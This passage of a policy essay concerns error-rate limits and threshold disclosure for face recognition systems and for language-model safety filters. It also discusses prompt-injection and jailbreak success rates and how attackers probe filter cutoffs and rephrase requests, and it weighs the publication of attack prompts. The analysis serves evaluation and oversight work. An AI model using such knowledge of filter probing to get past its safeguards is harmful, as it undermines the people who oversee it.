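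The company also had evidence that could have helped it choose a better threshold. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and alerts with low scores were more likely to be false. Rite Aid didn't change its policies in response. Employees couldn't tell which matches were weak, because the alerts generally didn't show scores.

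A higher threshold would have prevented some of the false alerts, but Rite Aid could have prevented many others without changing it. Employees enrolled blurred and badly lit photographs, and the software compared shoppers with people enrolled on the other side of the country. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Searching only local entries would have cut false alerts sharply at the same threshold, because they rise roughly in proportion to the size of the database, but no vendor can build that decision into a default score.

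### What the FTC required

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores and online shops for five years. If the company uses it after that, or uses any other biometric surveillance on shoppers in the meantime, it must test the system before deployment and at least once a year. The tests must closely match real use, including what employees do, and must measure how often the system is wrong and whether that rate differs significantly by characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

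Rite Aid must also review its database every month and remove any image associated with two or more wrong results. It must stop using a system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the system's outputs are "likely to be accurate", or if it can't promptly eliminate a risk of substantial harm.

These provisions set neither a threshold nor a maximum error rate, so a software update won't make them obsolete, but they leave some uncertainty about what "likely to be accurate" means. Suppose 1,000 people enter a store and one of them is in the database. The system catches 90% of people in the database and falsely alerts on 0.1% of everyone else. On average it produces 0.9 correct alerts and about one false alert, so slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong and it doesn't meet the "likely to be accurate" standard.

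But the FTC defines inaccurate outputs to include false negatives. Rite Aid could therefore argue that every decision not to send an alert is an output, and that the system is correct about 99.9% of the time. Counting only alerts as outputs makes more sense, because employees act on alerts, but a numerical limit would have avoided the argument.

### Fixing an error rate instead of a threshold

In Britain, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests that a live facial recognition system should falsely alert on no more than one in 1,000 passers-by in most situations. A senior officer in each force decides what false alert rate is acceptable, and the force then looks for a threshold that finds as many wanted people as possible within that limit. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* confirms that forces must follow the College's guidance.

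The force can keep the same limit on errors when it changes software, though it has to repeat its measurements for the new product. One false alert per 1,000 people means the same thing for NEC's product and Corsight's, while a score of 0.6 does not.

Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* shows how much discretion such a limit leaves. The UK agency adopted the limit of one in 1,000 for a trial to find people under deportation orders, then chose a threshold of 0.64. A lower threshold of 0.60 had also met the limit in the NPL test that the agency relied on, with one false alert per 6,000 people for a watchlist of 10,000 and one per 60,000 for a watchlist of 1,000.

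The agency chose 0.64 after considering NPL's finding of no false alerts at that setting. Its policy gives a hit rate of 89% at 0.60 but no hit rate at 0.64, so readers can't tell how many more people the trial would miss. The agency also concludes that the false alert rate at 0.64 was identical for every race, age and gender. The rate was zero for every group in the test, but a test with about 400 volunteers can't show that the true rates are equal. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the agency has since issued new rules that include accuracy thresholds.

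A limit on false alerts alone is also one-sided, since a camera that never sends an alert satisfies it. The College tells forces to measure the hit rate by putting volunteers on a watchlist and having them walk past the cameras, but it sets no minimum. A minimum would be useful because a force might then find that no threshold meets both limits, in which case it needs better software or cameras, or should not use the system.

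A system can meet an overall limit on false alerts even if its rate for one group is much higher, as would have happened for Black women in NPL's test of Corsight's software at a threshold of 50 with the larger watchlist. Applying the limit to each group would fix this but would require a much larger test. To be 95% confident that a group's rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent passes without a false alert. Six groups would require about 18,000 passes, and repeated walks by the same volunteers aren't fully independent.

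The College's guidance is also misleading about watchlists. According to the guidance, the number of people scanned has a great effect on the number of false alerts, and the size of the watchlist has a smaller one. In the simple model used earlier, doubling either one doubles the false alerts. A force that accepted the guidance might enlarge its watchlist tenfold without checking whether it was still within the limit.

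### Products without a default, and defaults for each use

A vendor could ship its software with no default threshold, so that every customer has to choose one. Nobody would then use 80% for police work just because it was the default. But customers may choose badly. Essex Police took its threshold of 0.6 from a test of another company's product, and the sheriff's office in Washington County said it used no threshold at all.

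Another option is to ask customers what they will use the software for and set the default accordingly. There is some public support for treating uses differently. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* reports a survey of 3,920 adults in which 88% thought live facial recognition was acceptable for tackling terrorist activity and 56% for tackling antisocial behaviour.

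Customers could declare the wrong use to get a looser setting, though a false declaration would at least leave a record. The categories of use also have to be narrow. "Policing" is too broad because it includes both a murder investigation, where detectives have days to check each face, and a street camera, where officers have a few seconds.

A better design would have the customer enter an acceptable error rate and the software calculate the threshold. If a police force accepts one false alert per 1,000 passers-by and its watchlist has 2,000 photographs, the software can allow one false match per 2 million comparisons. If the watchlist grows to 20,000, the software would automatically raise the threshold to allow only one per 20 million. This design uses the vendor's knowledge of the score scale without letting the vendor decide how many errors are acceptable. The calculation would still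 depend on the vendor's test data until the customer had measured the error rates with its own cameras.

### The people who bear the errors

A street camera's errors affect people such as passers-by whom police stop by mistake and victims of people the camera failed to recognise. Few of them could say whether 0.64 is a good threshold, but they could discuss whether it is worth missing one suspect to avoid stopping nine strangers. They have a better claim to answer that question than a software company does.

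William Webster (2026), the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, argues in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* that affected communities should have direct input into decisions. Webster proposes a committee that would include community groups and meet regularly, which would be more substantial than a general consultation. Oswald and colleagues want a permanent public advisory role within the regulator. Such a body could decide on thresholds only if someone showed it the error rates. In its survey, the Home Office asked people which offences justified face recognition, but the published questions didn't cover how many false alerts they would tolerate.

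Gikay (2026) proposes a single system of complaints and redress for people affected by police face recognition. Redress could influence the threshold without a vote. If the shop in the earlier example had to pay $500 to each customer it wrongly accused, its best cutoff would rise from 2% to 91%. Redress works only if people know that a false match caused their treatment. Rite Aid told employees not to reveal that it used face recognition, so its customers would have had trouble making a claim. The FTC's order requires Rite Aid, in most cases, to notify people when it takes harmful action against them because of an alert, and to investigate their complaints.

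These arguments favour splitting the decision. An independent laboratory should measure the error rates for each group. A public authority should then hear from people harmed by false alerts and people harmed by missed matches, and set the highest acceptable false alert rate and a minimum hit rate for each kind of use. The police force or shop should choose a threshold that meets both limits with its own cameras and database. It has the practical knowledge to do this, and the limits would stop it from ignoring the harm to other people.

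### The UK government's plan

In November 2026 the UK government set out its plan for new legislation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, and an independent oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that law enforcement technologies must undergo independent tests for bias. The oversight body will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. The government will consult this body when writing the code of practice for police, and a separate code will cover businesses.

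Neither the announcement nor the outline of the framework gives anyone responsibility for match thresholds. The consultation that preceded them called for Parliament, ministers, oversight bodies and police to share responsibility for "threshold setting". In context, though, the phrase meant deciding how strong a justification police need before they interfere with someone's privacy, not the score at which two faces count as a match.

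Parliament has good reason to keep scores out of the legislation. Webster warns that a law written around a specific technology will soon be out of date, and Oswald and colleagues expect that a closed list of technologies would need revision almost as soon as it came into force. The code of practice is a better place for an error limit. If the code doesn't include one, police will probably continue to choose the threshold themselves, as they did when they reversed the higher threshold for custody searches in 2024.

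The Home Office describes the algorithm in the new custody search software as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027. NPL's test supports that description only within a certain range of thresholds, but police could choose a threshold outside that range and the software would keep its official approval. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* includes an explicit condition in its assurance, summarising NPL's results as showing no statistically significant group differences "at current police settings". An approval should specify the range of thresholds it covers and lapse if a force moves outside it.

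In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether individual applications work and are acceptable, and how national technical standards would emerge. The statement doesn't mention match thresholds, but in a February submission Webster had called for careful monitoring and auditing of operational thresholds, and for evaluations that compare errors at different settings. Webster also warned there that suppliers' own assessments could replace independent tests, which are slow and expensive.

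Webster wanted the regulator to own and update the code of practice, whereas the government intends to write it and consult the regulator. Ministers answer to voters, so they have a reasonable claim to settle the value question. But they are also responsible for reducing crime, and may give more weight to missed suspects than to people wrongly stopped.

Webster also proposes that the regulator approve types of technology rather than individual systems. Such a regulator could set one error rate for all face recognition products, but could not set one score threshold for them all.

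### Filters on language models

The UK plan concerns biometric and similar technologies, so it doesn't cover chatbot filters. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic choose the settings for those filters themselves, and Microsoft also decides which customers may turn its filter off.

Outside bodies have some indirect influence over the companies. METR can examine a model and publish its judgement, as it did for Claude Mythos 5.2, but it can't order a company to tighten a filter. The FTC has legal power, and its case against Rite Aid relied on a general ban on unfair business practices that isn't limited to face recognition. The FTC could in principle bring a similar case against a company that set a chatbot filter without testing it, though probably only after the product was in use.

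The companies have a stronger claim to set these cutoffs than a shop has to set its own for face recognition. They see the attempts to get past their filters, and they may need to change a setting within hours. If a regulator had to approve each change, a known weakness could stay open for weeks. But many of the people a missed request could hurt, such as the victims of a cyberattack, are not the company's customers. A company will notice lost sales from a filter that annoys harmless users much sooner than from one that is too loose.

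An outside evaluator could enforce a limit on false alarms by keeping a private sample of harmless requests and checking that a filter blocks no more than, say, one in 1,000 of them. A minimum hit rate would be harder to enforce. Attackers change their wording once they learn what gets through, so a rate measured one month may overstate the next month's. The evaluator would have to keep collecting new attacks and repeating the test. Between tests, the company could tighten the filter as long as it stayed within the limit on harmless requests.

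## What should an evaluation disclose about its settings?

An outside body can enforce a limit on errors only if it knows which settings produced the measured error rates. A biometric testing standard requires testers to report the threshold they used. The EU's laws on AI and online platforms require companies to report a system's accuracy, but not the threshold behind that figure.

### What existing rules require

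The biometric standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), is the most demanding. The report of any test that claims to conform to it must state the thresholds used, "and those recommended for the target application (if different)". It must also give both error rates over the range of thresholds tested, the size of the database and details of any abnormal cases left out of the analysis. ISO/IEC deprecates the area under the curve and other single-number summaries. But the standard is voluntary, doesn't require anyone to publish the test report, and makes estimates of uncertainty optional.

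Amazon's service card for Rekognition gives error rates only at a threshold of 95%. A customer who uses the default of 80%, or the 99% that Amazon recommended to police, can't tell from the card how often the software will be wrong.

NPL explains that face searches usually have a second setting, the number of top matches to return. ISO/IEC considers the false positive identification rate meaningless for a system that returns a fixed number of faces whatever their scores. An evaluation of such a system should report how many faces it returns.

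The EU's AI Act requires less disclosure. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels and the metrics behind them "in the accompanying instructions of use", which are written for customers rather than the public. It doesn't mention thresholds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article will apply from December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III and from August 2028 to those under Annex I.

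The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Its Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Reproducing a chatbot test requires knowing the system prompt, the temperature and the number of tries, so a developer that follows the code has to record these settings. But the three criteria don't require the developer to publish them.

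The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means" they use to moderate content, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Most platforms have had to do this at least once a year since February 2024, though small companies are exempt. The requirement doesn't mention the classifier's cutoff.

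Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that the law leaves room for deficient reporting because it doesn't define accuracy or specify what data to use and who decides which posts really broke the rules. A platform that defined accuracy as the share of its decisions that were correct could report 99% for a filter that removed nothing, as in the earlier example of 10,000 messages. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates for the reports, but readers can compare two platforms' figures only if both measured accuracy the same way.

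DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes how an attempt to investigate an automated system using Meta's disclosures ended because they didn't include the necessary figures. It concludes that counts of a system's actions can't show whether those actions were correct, because that takes human judgement.

The US guidance on language models is more detailed but voluntary, so it doesn't require companies to publish their settings. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft says evaluators should document their settings, including the number of trials per test item, and "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft also describes releasing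 transcripts as an emerging practice. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, adds that evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors.

The NIST draft and the International Network's guide are two of the most detailed documents on running language model tests. Both focus on what models can do, and the Network's guide explicitly excludes refusal testing, so neither was written for the tests that produce attack success rates and over-refusal rates.

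Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* partly fills this gap, because its principles apply to all kinds of evaluation. The department wants evaluators to disclose the model version, the temperature and the prompts. If a language model judges the answers, evaluators should also disclose its version and instructions, and explain how far people checked its verdicts.

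### Four recent results

The 2026 results below come from tests of two developers' models, a nonprofit's test of consumer products and an academic study, and each percentage measures something different.

| Result | What the percentage counts | What a reader needs to interpret it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, prompt injection: 2.0% | Cases in which an attack succeeded within 15 attempts | The success rate per attempt |
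| GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden instructions: 3.77% | Single attempts that succeeded, on average | The rate after repeated attempts |
| Seven AI services, voting questions: 13.9% | Answers that were inaccurate or outdated | Separate rates for the websites and the developer interfaces |
| Llama 2 7B, harmful requests: 50% | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 100, at a temperature of 0.8 | The total number of harmful answers |

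The missing number can make a large difference. If Gray Swan always made all 15 attempts on Claude Opus 5, the success rate per attempt could range from 0.13%, if each successful case succeeded only once, to 2.0%, if each succeeded on all 15 attempts. Even the exact rate wouldn't be comparable with OpenAI's 3.77%, because the companies used different attacks.

For Llama 2, the 50% could reflect anywhere from 25 to 2,500 harmful answers out of 5,000, so readers would learn much more about ordinary use from the total number of harmful answers.

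The nonprofit that tested the voting answers could settle part of its dispute with Anthropic by publishing two error rates for Claude, one for the website and one for the API, along with the number of answers used to calculate each.

### A minimum record

Based on these rules and disputes, every evaluation could include a short record beside its headline figure. The middle column shows this record for NPL's test of the live face recognition software used by Essex Police, and the last column shows the equivalent for a chatbot.

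| Item | NPL's test of Corsight | A chatbot test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Corsight Apollo 4 | Model, version and date |
| Conditions | Video from street cameras in London and Cardiff, on five bright summer days | Website, app or API, with the system prompt and filters used |
| Setting tested | Threshold of 55 | Temperature, number of tries and limit on answer length |
| Setting in use | Essex Police uses 55 | The product's default and any recommended setting |
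| Test cases | 401 volunteers, about 4,000 walks past the cameras, 180,000 photographs of other people | Number and source of harmful and harmless requests |
| What counts as an error | Any alert for a volunteer who isn't on the watchlist, and any missed volunteer who is | The judge, its cutoff and error rates, and how blocked requests count |
| Both error rates | 10.7% of people on the watchlist missed, 0.17% false alerts | Harmful answers and over-refusals |
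| Uncertainty | Seven false alerts, so a true rate of roughly 0.07% to 0.36% | Number of errors and a confidence interval |
| Pass mark | National guidance suggests at most one false alert per 1,000 people | The limit, and whether the evaluator set it before the test |
| Interests | Essex Police commissioned the test | Who paid, and any ties to the developer |

The record shows that the verdict depends on the size of the watchlist. At the same threshold, the software would fail the police guideline with 180,000 photographs and pass easily with 18,000. If a report gave the threshold but not the watchlist size, readers could not tell which verdict applied.

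NPL's test produced only seven false alerts, which is little evidence about how often they occur. Under ISO/IEC's "rule of 30", a test needs at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. NPL would have needed more than four times as many walks to expect that many. Its interval is probably also too narrow, because it assumes independent errors and one woman may have set off five of the seven alerts.

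Small chatbot tests also produce imprecise scores. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% is not clearly better.

The row on what counts as an error matters most for chatbots with filters. The biometric standard already requires testers to report the abnormal cases they exclude. A similar rule for chatbots would show whether the testing software had dropped requests that a filter blocked.

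### Stronger options

An evaluator can go further and publish the error rates at many thresholds. NPL did this for the police database search, so readers can see that the two measures of bias moved in opposite directions.

A plot can also show which points on two groups' curves share a threshold. ISO/IEC includes an example with separate curves for men and women and lines joining the points at the same threshold. Without those lines, a reader might compare women at one threshold with men at another, although a real system normally applies the same threshold to everyone.

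A chatbot has several settings, so a single curve can't cover them all. For misuse, the most useful curve probably shows the share of requests that have produced a harmful answer after one, ten, a hundred or more tries. It would have shown how many tries it took for Llama 3.1 8B to overtake Qwen 2.5 7B.

Reporting error rates at both the default and the recommended setting takes less work than publishing a curve. If the rates differ greatly, the developer should have to explain why it hasn't changed the default.

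Evaluators can also fix the settings before the test. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, has them choose and justify their methods and analysis in the design phase. This prevents them from trying several settings and reporting only the most flattering result. Suppose a developer tests five system prompts on 1,000 requests each, and the true harm rate is 2% for every prompt. If the results vary independently, the lowest measured rate will average about 1.5%.

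Fixed settings are less suited to measuring the most a model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore lets evaluators adjust their prompts as they go, provided they document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It still wants evaluators to use the same scoring rules and graders for every model.

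The strongest option is to release the individual scores or answers, so that anyone can apply a different cutoff or use a different judge without repeating the test. The ACLU and Amazon could have resolved much of their argument this way. ISO/IEC recommends keeping comparison scores and notes that they aren't personal data unless somebody links them to identities or to individual biometric data.

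Individual results also show patterns that are lost in an average. The Princeton researchers, who tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, used a language model to check full transcripts for broken rules. On a customer service benchmark, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which would not have shown up in the final accuracy scores. The researchers also found that mistakes in the benchmark's answer key had made models look overconfident when their answers were correct. Outsiders can find such mistakes only if they can see the questions and answers.

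Reporting the result for each question also helps outsiders estimate uncertainty. In a later publication, NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with a type of statistical model that can account for some questions being harder than others. In many cases, this measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Outsiders can't do this analysis with only the average score.

### Objections to disclosure

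The most serious objection is that disclosure may help people evade the system, but that depends on what the evaluator discloses. A wanted person who learns that a street camera uses a threshold of 55 still doesn't know what score their face will get. They learn more from the miss rate, which NPL published. With a content filter, an attacker can already find out whether a message gets through by sending it. Knowing the exact cutoff helps mainly if the service also returns scores, because the attacker can then see how close each version of a message comes to the cutoff.

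Attack prompts are much more dangerous to publish than thresholds, because others can copy them. The Canadian department recommends describing tests that use these prompts to the public in general terms and sending the working attack methods to the developer or a government body. It also recommends withholding questions about weapons and cyberattacks, and explaining instead how evaluators wrote and validated them.

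Police can justify keeping a threshold secret only if they publish the error rates at that setting. The threshold for UK custody searches is secret, and the official summary gives a hit rate but no false positive rate.

Some readers will find curves confusing. A single percentage is easier to read, but it can mislead people as badly as a poorly drawn curve can. ISO/IEC recommends against linear axes when error rates span several orders of magnitude, because these axes squeeze the best systems into a corner of the plot. An evaluator can avoid most of the confusion by giving the error rates at the setting in use first and putting the curve in an appendix.

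Cost is a good reason not to test every combination of settings. For example, three temperatures, two system prompts, filters on or off, and three judge cutoffs make 36 combinations. All three cutoffs can be applied to the same scored answers, so the evaluator needs 12 sets of answers. With 1,000 requests and ten tries per request, those sets contain 120,000 answers.

An evaluator who starts from the default and changes one setting at a time would need only five sets, or 50,000 answers, but would miss some interactions, such as a system prompt that helps only when the filter is off. Much of the minimum record takes almost no work to report, because the evaluator already knows the temperature and the number of tries. The International Network considers it an open question whether versions of evaluations that use fewer resources are good practice, so an evaluator who shortens a test should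 at least report how.

Companies may also want to keep system prompts and filter designs secret from competitors. They can still disclose whether the evaluation used a system prompt and how it changed both error rates. A regulator or independent laboratory could read the prompt and check that the product uses it.

| Detail | Public | Regulator or trusted evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature, number of tries and the judge's error rates | In full | In full |
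| Cutoff of a filter that attackers probe | Both error rates at that cutoff | The exact cutoff |
| Attack methods | Their general type and number | The full prompts and transcripts |
| Questions on weapons or cyberattacks | How the evaluator wrote and checked them | The full set |
| Confidential system prompt | Whether it was on, and its effect | The full text |

Evaluators may also need to keep test questions private because developers could train later models on published ones, deliberately or not. Scores would then no longer show how a model handles new questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce this risk substantially. An independent body could keep the withheld questions and compare a model's scores on them with its scores on the published ones.

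This division lets companies call embarrassing details sensitive. Each public report should therefore list what the company has withheld, why, and who outside the company has seen it. Even this disclosure has limits. In the case of Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on AI research, readers know that an outside evaluator examined the evidence, but they can't judge for themselves how strong it is.
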